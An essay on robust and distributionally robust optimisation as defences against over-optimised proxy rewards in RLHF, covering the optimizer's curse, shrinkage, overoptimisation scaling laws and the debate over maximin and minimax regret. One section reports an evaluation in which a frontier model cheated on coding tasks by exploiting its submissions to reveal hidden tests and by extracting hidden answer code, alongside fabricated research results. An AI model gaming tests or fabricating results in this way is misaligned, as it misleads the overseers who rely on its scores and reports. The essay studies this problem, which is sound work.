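# Robust and distributionally robust optimisation as defences against over-optimised proxy rewards

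## Why maximising an estimated reward disappoints

Robust optimisation is a method for making decisions when some numbers in the problem are uncertain. The decision-maker lists all the values those numbers might take, works out the worst result each option could have, and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same method to a set of probability distributions that might be correct, guarding against the worst of them. Both methods come from operations research and control engineering. AI researchers now use them to address a problem in training, where a system that maximises a score can raise the score while what it was meant to measure gets worse.

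The *true reward* is what the designer wants to achieve, which cannot be observed directly during training. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises instead. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a situation or prompt to probabilities of actions or responses. *Over-optimisation* begins when further optimisation still raises the proxy reward but the true reward stalls or falls.

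### Where the proxy comes from

For language models, the proxy usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate responses that people wrote. Second, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train another network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. They ask for comparisons because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

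The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the votes, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. The votes depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to a reward function fits the data equally well. People judge only a tiny share of the responses that a language model could give, and the reward model's scores for the rest are extrapolations.

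Developers know this, and they put a brake on the last stage. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference policy. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gave one time in a hundred, its KL divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). "Best-of-$n$" sampling optimises without further training by drawing $n$ responses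 from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts understood much of this problem long before anyone trained a language model this way. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed.

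Suppose a decision-maker estimates three options, each worth exactly 0, with independent standard normal errors, and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is still worth 0. The average rises to 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with a hundred. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through the formula for the distribution of a maximum, from which these averages follow.

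The general proof is two inequalities long. Call the winner $w$ and the option that is truly best $b$, and write $\hat v$ for estimates and $v$ for true values. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because $b$ is worth at least as much as $w$, and the second because $w$ had the higher estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So on average the winner's estimate is either too high or exactly right, and any bias comes from selecting the option with the highest estimate.

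The optimiser's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. With values of −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article, which had put the first overestimate at only 0.22 because of a simulation error.

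Errors do less damage when all options share them. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate has a 75% chance of being too high. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. A reward model's mistake therefore does harm when it raises the scores of some responses more than others, but not when it raises them all equally.

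In the example where every option is worth 0, choosing the highest estimate leaves the decision-maker too optimistic but no worse off. Uneven errors are worse because they can change which option is chosen. Suppose that one option is worth 1 and the decision-maker measures it exactly, while ten others are worth 0 and carry independent standard normal errors. The good option has the highest estimate only 18% of the time. With a hundred such rivals, it has the highest estimate about three times in a hundred million. Choosing the highest estimate partly selects for large errors, and this effect grows with the number of options, which for a language model is the enormous number of responses it could give.

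### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with scepticism, in a precise sense. Before looking at them, the decision-maker writes down a *prior*: a probability distribution for what options of this kind tend to be worth. Bayes' rule then combines prior and estimate, and the decision-maker ranks the options by the resulting averages, the posterior means. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau_0^2$, and the estimate $\hat v$ has error variance $s^2$, the posterior mean is

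$$m + \frac{\tau_0^2}{\tau_0^2 + s^2}\,(\hat v - m)$$

The fraction shrinks each estimate towards the prior mean, and shrinks noisier estimates more. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2, and option B has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. A shrinks to 0.6 and B to 1.6, so B is the better choice, although A had the higher estimate.

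Choosing by posterior mean removes the disappointment because the posterior mean is by definition the average true value given the estimates. Whichever option the decision-maker picks, its true value will on average equal its posterior mean. A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), adds that the choices also get better on average, because the decision-maker is now maximising expected true value.

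All of this assumes that the prior is right. If it is wider than the real spread of values, the estimates shrink too little and some of the winner's curse remains. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions come from. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection. Their version of shrinkage adds correction factors specific to each experiment, and in evaluations at Meta Platforms it reduced bias more than existing methods. A company that runs many similar experiments can learn from its records what a typical effect looks like. The designer of a reward model has no such record for responses unlike any that people have judged, and an optimised policy tends to produce such responses.

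### When the true reward falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement of what happens next. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. With this *gold reward model* they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

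The proxy score kept climbing, roughly in a straight line when plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score climbed with it at first, flattened, peaked and went down. Two formulas fit the gold curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early rise and $\beta$ the later fall, and each method has its own pair. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the policy is no better than it was before optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and found that it still fit when they later tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

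Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but not a measurably higher gold score, so its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Divergence was also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation.

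The optimizer's curse alone cannot produce the downward part of the curve. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the expected gold reward at a given proxy score follows the shrinkage formula above. With equal variances, the expected gold reward rises half as much as the proxy, which is disappointing, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

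A defence that shrinks every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so the optimiser still selects the same bad ones. A useful correction has to lower scores most for the responses where the proxy is least reliable.

Gao and colleagues point out that the gold reward model in their experiment is not a person, so the curves leave out any difference between what people label as better and what they want. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

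Would more data make the problem go away? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, reran the best-of-$n$ experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They also proved a ceiling. In a simplified model where true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy can gain more than

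$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over a reference policy that ignores reward. $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no information left to work with.

Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In the experiments, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy and noiseless labels. A plain $\log M$ fit almost as well (0.990), so the exact curve is uncertain for that proxy, but growth in proportion to $M$ fit badly (0.571). Raising the peak therefore takes much more data. The rewards in these experiments came from a gold model, and the law has yet to be tested on human preferences.

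### Frontier models and their scorers

Newer and more capable systems still raise the score without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

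METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how it counts the runs in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. If METR counts such runs as failures, which is its normal practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon exceeds 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

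OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks and of fabricated research results in its system card for GPT-5.6, according to the trade publication R&D World. METR observed the behaviour in a test, which is not the same as measuring reward rise and fall during training, and it adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But the structure is the same as in the work of Gao and colleagues, because the score on a task is a proxy for the ability to do it, and here the two differed by a factor of more than twenty. In 2022 Gao and colleagues set aside the case where a policy actively manipulates its proxy because their models were too weak for it, but that reason no longer holds.

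### Maximising the minimum

Shrinkage needs a prior that designers rarely have, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves without regard to where the proxy is wrong. Robust optimisation replaces the single proxy with a set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The expectation is the average reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if $r$ were the true reward, over prompts $x$ drawn from a distribution $\rho$ and the responses $y$ that the policy gives. The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward function that the designer treats as possibly true. The minimum is the lowest average that any of these functions yields for the policy, and the maximum selects the policy whose lowest average is highest, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Because the worst reward function is chosen after the policy,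 a policy that looks good under only one optimistic reward function gains nothing from it.

A simple case in Ben-Haim's notes assumes that each option's true value lies within $h$ standard errors of its estimate, so its worst possible value is the estimate minus $h$ standard errors. With $h = 1$, option A from the shrinkage example drops from 3 to 1 and option B drops from 2 to 1.5. B again ranks higher, but this method requires choosing $h$ instead of a prior.

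In return, the designer gets a lower bound on the policy's true average reward. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, that average is at least as high as the minimum, however many options the optimiser searched through. Unbiased estimates of each option don't provide this guarantee, as the example of the hundred worthless options showed. The bound may be very low, though, and its usefulness depends on the choice of $\mathcal{R}$. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains only the proxy, the formula is ordinary maximisation and has the same faults. If it contains every conceivable reward function, all policies have the same terrible worst case, so the formula can't rank them. The designer also has to fix a zero point, because comparisons determine the reward only up to an additive constant, and without a zero point the minimum is unbounded below.

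## Worst-case decision rules and the objections to them

Statisticians and economists have argued about maximising the minimum payoff since about 1950, and a simple example illustrates most of their disagreement. A decision-maker can keep the status quo, which pays 0, or adopt a new option, which gains 10 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2. Nobody knows which state holds.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst payoff |
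|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New option | 10 | −1 | −1 |

Under maximin, the decision-maker keeps the status quo because its worst payoff is higher. Randomising doesn't change this, because adopting the new option with probability $p$ has an expected payoff of $-p$ in state 2, which is below 0 unless $p$ is zero.

### Wald's game against nature

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, built a general theory of statistics around this rule. He considers a statistician who does not know which probability distribution produces the data, only that it belongs to a given class. Before any data arrive, the statistician chooses a *decision function*, a plan that assigns an action to every result the data might show. A plan's *risk* under a distribution is the average loss it would cause, plus the cost of collecting the data. A minimax plan $\delta_0$ makes the highest risk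 in the class as low as possible:

$$\sup_{F}\ r(F,\delta_0)\ \le\ \sup_{F}\ r(F,\delta)\qquad\text{for every plan } \delta$$

Here $r(F,\delta)$ is the risk of plan $\delta$ under distribution $F$. When the problem is stated in payoffs instead of losses, the same rule is called maximin.

Wald pointed out that this is a two-person game of the kind that John von Neumann had analysed in 1928. The statistician chooses a plan, and an imaginary opponent ("nature") chooses the distribution and wins whatever the statistician loses. Wald claimed only that a minimax plan seems reasonable when the statistician has no prior or does not know it. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) remarks that Wald never offered an argument for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some people.

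The game also shows which beliefs would lead to the same choice. Suppose the opponent draws the state at random and the statistician knows the probabilities. The statistician can then pick the plan that does best on average. The *least favourable prior* is the distribution under which this best plan does as badly as possible. Wald proved that, under mild conditions, a minimax plan is the best response to this prior.

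In the table, a decision-maker who gives state 1 probability $\pi$ expects $10\pi - (1-\pi) = 11\pi - 1$ from the new option. If $\pi$ is at most 1/11, the highest expected payoff available is 0, from the status quo. No prior makes this maximum lower, so all priors with $\pi \le 1/11$ are least favourable. Maximin therefore leads to the same choice as a belief that state 2 is at least ten times as likely as state 1.

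### When data make no difference

Now suppose the decision-maker can run a free test that gives the right answer 99% of the time in either state. Adopting the new option only after a favourable result gains 9.9 on average in state 1 and loses 0.01 in state 2. Since −0.01 is less than 0, maximin still keeps the status quo. A different test, however accurate, could change the choice only if it had a result that never occurs in state 2, because any plan that sometimes adopts the new option in state 2 has a negative average there.

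This happens because the least favourable prior, once the test is available, gives state 1 a probability of at most 1/991, so low that even a favourable result cannot make the new option worth adopting. A better test makes this prior correspondingly more extreme.

As Manski records in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" in a 1951 article and objected that its user might still act as if ignorant no matter how much experimenting they had done. His book gives an example. A man about to climb a ladder realises that it may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1 in either case. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and costs 10 if it is not. Under maximin he throws the old ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound.

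Manski proved a version of this in 2004 for a planner choosing between an established treatment with a known success rate and an innovation with an unknown one. The planner runs a trial of the innovation and counts the successes. Any plan that adopts the innovation after some trial results will sometimes adopt it when it is worse, because those results can occur then too. The plan's worst average success rate is therefore below the known rate, so the maximin planner never adopts the innovation.

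Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, generalise the result to cases where even unlimited data would not show which option is better. In their main example, a government has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide whether to adopt it at home. They prove that ignoring the data is maximin optimal whenever the status quo has its worst case in a state where it is also the better option. In that state no plan can beat the status quo, so none can have a better worst case.

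The same reasoning applies to rewards. Let the reference policy be the status quo, and score each policy under each reward function by its gain over the reference policy. If every other policy does worse than the reference policy under at least one reward function in the uncertainty set, maximin returns the reference policy. People's comparisons can change this result only by removing reward functions from the set.

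The usual reply to Savage's objection is to remove states that the data make implausible. A decision-maker could discard state 2 whenever the observed test result would have had a probability below 5% in that state. A favourable result has a probability of 1% in state 2, so after seeing one, the decision-maker discards that state and adopts the new option. The guarantee then no longer holds without exception, because in state 2 the decision-maker adopts the wrong option one time in a hundred. This plan still fails by Wald's standard because it loses 0.01 on average in state 2. Few people would give up a gain of 9.9 to avoid that loss, so the weakness seems to lie in insisting on the guarantee in every state, whatever the data show.

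### Savage's regret

Savage's own remedy was to judge each option by its *regret* in each state, which is the highest payoff available in that state minus the option's payoff. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

| | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| New option | 0 | 1 | 1 |
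| New option with probability 10/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 |

If the decision-maker adopts the new option with probability $p$, the regret is $10(1-p)$ in state 1 and $p$ in state 2. The maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 10/11$.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the general formula for two options. Write $M_{\text{new}}$ for the most by which the new option could beat the status quo in any state, and $M_{\text{old}}$ for the most by which the status quo could beat the new option. The new option's share is

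$$\frac{M_{\text{new}}}{M_{\text{new}}+M_{\text{old}}} = \frac{10}{10+1}$$

Manski interprets this as a share of a population. A health planner who does not know which of two treatments is better would give each treatment to some patients. This avoids giving everyone the worse treatment and produces evidence about both.

Under minimax regret, the decision-maker uses the result of the 99% test, adopting the new option after every favourable result and after about 8% of the unfavourable ones. This cuts the largest regret from 0.91 to 0.09. Randomising can also help in gathering the data. In one of Savage's examples, a player faces three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess the denomination of the odd one. The player loses 8 for a wrong guess and 1 for looking at a coin. Guessing at random without looking limits the expected regret to 4. Always looking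 at the first coin can limit it only to 5, because that coin may or may not be the odd one. Looking at a coin chosen at random, and guessing that the odd coin is of the other kind, limits it to $1 + 8/3$, or about 3.67.

Minimax regret also avoids a difficulty that maximin has with learned rewards. Suppose that both options paid 11 more in state 2. The status quo would then pay 0 or 11, and the new option would pay 10 in either state. Maximin now picks the new option, but minimax regret gives the same answer as before because the better option in each state is still better by the same amount. Minimax regret therefore does not need the zero point that people's comparisons cannot supply, which is one of its attractions for training language models.

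Savage defended minimax regret by imagining someone who urges him to take a different option on the strength of a broker's tip. He replies that his own choice can turn out worse than the best option by at most a known amount, and that the other person cannot guarantee so low a limit. The reply is convincing when the amount is small, and Savage thought that inexpensive observations often make it small. But in 1954 he also gave an example where the rule does badly, an offer of an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, although Savage expected his readers to see betting against obsolescence as a very sound investment. In the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

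Researchers dispute whether minimax regret can also lead people to ignore data. Manski cites a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye showing that minimax regret yields a rule that ignores the data if a planner can treat people differently according to a continuous characteristic, such as exact age, and assumes nothing about how results at one age bear on another. This seems less absurd than the ladder, because under those assumptions a trial provides almost no information about a new patient. Montiel Olea and colleagues conclude from the results so far that the problem is more serious for maximin in realistic decisions.

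Montiel Olea and colleagues find a different problem with minimax regret. When the data leave enough doubt about which option is better, infinitely many plans are minimax-regret optimal, and these plans can lead to different decisions. In their example, which uses numbers based on an earlier empirical application, a government learns about a policy from other countries' results. If the most similar country reports an effect of 19, then by their formulas one optimal plan gives the policy to everyone and another gives it to about 91% of people. They suggest choosing the optimal plan that randomises over the narrowest range of results.

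### Options that should not matter

Chernoff (1954), in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions*, objected that regret depends on options that nobody chooses. For example, a decision-maker must pick one of two options without randomising. Option A pays 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and option B pays 2 and 4. The largest regret is 4 for A and 6 for B, so minimax regret picks A. If option C, which pays 1 and 7, is added, the largest regret becomes 7 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. Minimax regret then picks B over A, even though C is not chosen and the payoffs of A and B have not changed.

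| | Payoffs | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 2, 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1, 7 | – | 7 |

Adding C changes the choice from A to B, even though the payoffs of A and B stay the same and C is not chosen. C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 4 to 7, which increases A's largest regret but not B's.

Randomising would remove the problem in this example. With all three options available, choosing A or C with equal probability limits the expected regret to 3.5, and the rule no longer picks B. Savage showed that the problem can persist even with randomising, and a slightly larger example confirms it. Among three options that pay (14, 0), (11, 6) and (8, 9), minimax regret picks the second, with a largest regret of 3. If an option that pays (0, 15) is added, the rule switches to the third, with a largest regret of 6, and no mixture does better.

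Savage agreed that this would be absurd in a rule that claimed to find the best option. He compared it to a customer who switches an order from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. But he denied that anyone made that claim for minimax regret, which he saw as a practical rule for use when the decision-maker's probabilities are too vague to determine what is best. He also thought the behaviour was natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose was available.

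Maximin does not have this fault, because it scores each option by that option's own worst payoff, which no other option can alter. But it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, as Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024) note in an earlier version of their paper. Under this axiom, mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of them is preferable. Suppose one bet pays 1 in state 1 only and another pays 1 in state 2 only. Both have a worst payoff of 0, so maximin treats them as equally good. If each is mixed half and half with the second bet, the first mixture pays 0.5 on average in both states. The second mixture is still the second bet, with a worst payoff of 0, so maximin prefers the first mixture.

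Montiel Olea and colleagues study problems in which even unlimited data could leave open which option is better. They prove that in these problems no plan is at least as good as another in every state and better in some. Discarding every plan that another plan beats therefore cannot replace the two rules, because it removes nothing. The decision-maker has to adopt some further principle and accept its faults. Chernoff's example means that when a designer trains a policy by minimax regret, the choice between two policies can depend on a third that the designer would never deploy.

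### Protection in one place, losses elsewhere

A worst-case rule counts an improvement in the worst case, however small, as worth any sacrifice elsewhere. The standard example is an estimate of a proportion. A statistician observes $x$ successes in $n$ trials and wants to estimate the success probability $p$. The loss is the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion, $x/n$, whose risk is $p(1-p)/n$. The minimax estimate is

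$$\frac{x+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n}$$

With 100 trials this is $(x+5)/110$, as though the statistician had seen five more successes and five more failures. Its variance is $100\,p(1-p)/12{,}100$, and its squared bias is $(5-10p)^2/12{,}100$. Adding the two cancels the terms in $p$ and leaves $25/12{,}100$, or 0.00207, whatever the true value of $p$.

| True $p$ | Risk of the sample proportion | Risk of the minimax estimate |
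|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.7 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.8 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.9 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.99 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimate has the lower risk only when $p$ lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Its risk is at most 17% lower, but it is more than twice as high at $p = 0.9$ and about 21 times as high at $p = 0.99$.

The minimax estimator's trade-off gets worse as the sample grows. Savage works out an example with 100,000 trials, which he credits to Herman Rubin. The sample proportion's risk is never more than 0.64% above the minimax risk, and it is lower when $p$ differs from a half by 0.04 or more. Anyone who gives less than 84% probability to $p$ being between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the sample proportion.

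The least favourable prior is a bell-shaped distribution around a half, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for 100 trials and 0.03 for 100,000. A real person's opinion about $p$ would not grow narrower because someone planned a larger experiment. Minimax regret does not avoid this problem, because a perfect guess has zero loss in every state, so regret equals risk.

One reply is that the statistician chose the wrong loss. If the loss is instead the squared error divided by $p(1-p)$, so that errors near 0 and 1 count for more, then the sample proportion is the minimax estimate. But the loss function then has to reflect which errors matter, and a designer who gets it slightly wrong may protect against the wrong errors. Jacob Wolfowitz suggested tolerating a small increase in the worst-case risk instead. Savage objected that the size of the tolerance would be arbitrary, and that anyone who applied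 it repeatedly would end up treating all outcomes as equal. His objection is stronger if the tolerance is meant as an axiom of rational choice than if it is used as a practical guide. A designer can calculate how both estimates perform over the whole range of $p$, see that the sample proportion is slightly worse in the middle and far better near the ends, and choose on that basis.

### Improbable disasters

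Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses the probabilities of the states. In the opening table, maximin keeps the status quo even if state 2 has a probability of one in a million, and the share under minimax regret is 10/11 whatever that probability is.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) made this his central objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He describes someone in New York choosing between two job offers. One job is tedious, badly paid and close to home. The other is excellent, but it is in Chicago, and taking it means flying there on a plane that might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a tedious job, so under maximin this person stays in New York. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let behaviour depend on possible disasters regardless of how unlikely they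 are.

His target was the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice. Rawls thought the rule suitable when people have no reliable basis for probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options. He had not recommended it for everyday choices. The flight to Chicago fails the first two conditions, because a passenger has good statistics on plane crashes and cares a great deal about a better job.

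Harsanyi would not grant the first condition even where evidence is missing. He held that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat the possibilities as equally likely and maximise expected utility. In the opening table, this gives the new option an average of 4.5. If an outcome is unacceptable, the decision-maker can give it a very low utility, and will then avoid options that could lead to it unless it is very unlikely. But the probability each outcome gets depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If someone splits state 2 into eleven ways for the new option to fail, and treats all twelve states as equally likely, the new option's average drops to about −0.08.

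Most decisions fall between Harsanyi's flight and complete ignorance. Savage discusses a manufacturer of paper napkins who does not know how good the products are or how the public will react to their quality. Applying minimax strictly to both uncertainties would put the manufacturer out of business, because the public might reject the napkins whatever their quality. Savage observes that manufacturers in practice use their own probability judgements about the public and use worst-case methods only for the quality of the product.

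### A set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior*, found a decision rule for cases where the probabilities are neither fully known nor fully unknown. They started from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and someone draws one ball. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. But most also prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow.

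No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. Both bets in the second pair win on yellow, so the second choice implies that black is more likely than red. Together, the choices violate the sure-thing principle, a basic axiom of Savage's theory under which an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg reported that many people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices after he explained this.

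Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the single prior with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of priors and value each option by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_P\big[u(f)\big]$$

Here $u(f)$ is the utility of what option $f$ pays. For the urn, suppose the set contains every possible split of the 60 balls. The lowest average payoff is then $33 for the bet on red and $0 for the bet on black. It is $67 for the bet on black or yellow, whatever the split, and $33 for the bet on red or yellow. The rule therefore ranks red above black, and black or yellow above red or yellow, which matches both of Ellsberg's choices.

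Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which patterns of choice lead to this formula. Their main change from expected utility is to weaken the independence axiom, so that mixing two options with the same third option must preserve their order only if the third option has the same payoff in every state. They also added an axiom that anyone indifferent between two options considers a mixture of them at least as good as either. The preference for the mixed bets under maximin in the earlier example violates the full independence axiom but is consistent with both the weaker version and the added axiom.

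The rule is Wald's maximin if the set contains every probability distribution, and ordinary expected utility if it contains only one. Most of the important cases lie between these extremes. Suppose, in the opening table, that the probability of state 1 is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5. The new option's lowest average is $11 \times 0.05 - 1 = -0.45$, so the decision-maker keeps the status quo. The decision-maker still uses data, because after a favourable result from the 99% test, Bayes' rule raises the lowest probability from 0.05 to 0.84 and the lowest average to 8.2, and the decision-maker adopts the new option. Harsanyi's job-seeker can also fly to Chicago, as long as every prior in the set gives a crash a very low probability.

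Both answers depend on the set of priors. If it includes a prior that gives state 1 a probability of zero, Bayes' rule leaves that probability at zero after any result, so the decision-maker never adopts the new option. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set is derived from a person's choices, not from evidence, so someone who wants to use the rule has to construct the set another way. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, for example, use models close to one they trust.

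Another objection applies to a rule that Savage proposed for groups whose members hold different probabilities. The group picks the option that minimises the largest regret any member expects. In Savage's example, Peter and Paul must place a joint bet on which side has won an election. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. If they bet on whichever side has the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each expects only about a 0.08% chance of losing. They can therefore agree on the bet, although no sample will change either man's mind. But Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because the number of people who hold an opinion doesn't affect its influence. Maxmin expected utility has the same feature, since a single pessimistic prior can decide the choice however many priors in the set favour another option.

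### When information hurts

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that people who make Ellsberg's choices will also do things that most economists consider irrational, such as refusing free information.

Suppose a person holds the bet on black or yellow, whose average is $67 under every prior in the set. Before the ball's colour becomes public, a friend will say whether it is yellow. If it is, the person has won, and exchanging the bet for one on red or yellow would make no difference. If it is not, the ball is red or black, and the person updates each prior by Bayes' rule. The probability of black then ranges from 0 to 2/3, and that of red from 1/3 to 1. The lowest average is $0 for a bet on black and $33 for a bet on red, so the person would like to make the exchange.

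The person therefore preferred the bet on black or yellow before the news, but after either piece of news would be at least as willing to hold the bet on red or yellow. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. Someone who foresees it would pay up to $33 to stop the friend from telling them the news, because hearing it means ending up with the bet on red or yellow, which is worth only $33 today.

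Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that the person is really paying for commitment, since the information would do no harm if the person could commit to the original bet. Wald's theory includes such a commitment, because the statistician chooses the entire plan before seeing the data. A designer who trains a policy once against a fixed uncertainty set is in a similar position. The inconsistency returns if the designer collects new comparisons, updates the set and trains again, because the policy that was best in the worst case before the update may not be best after it.

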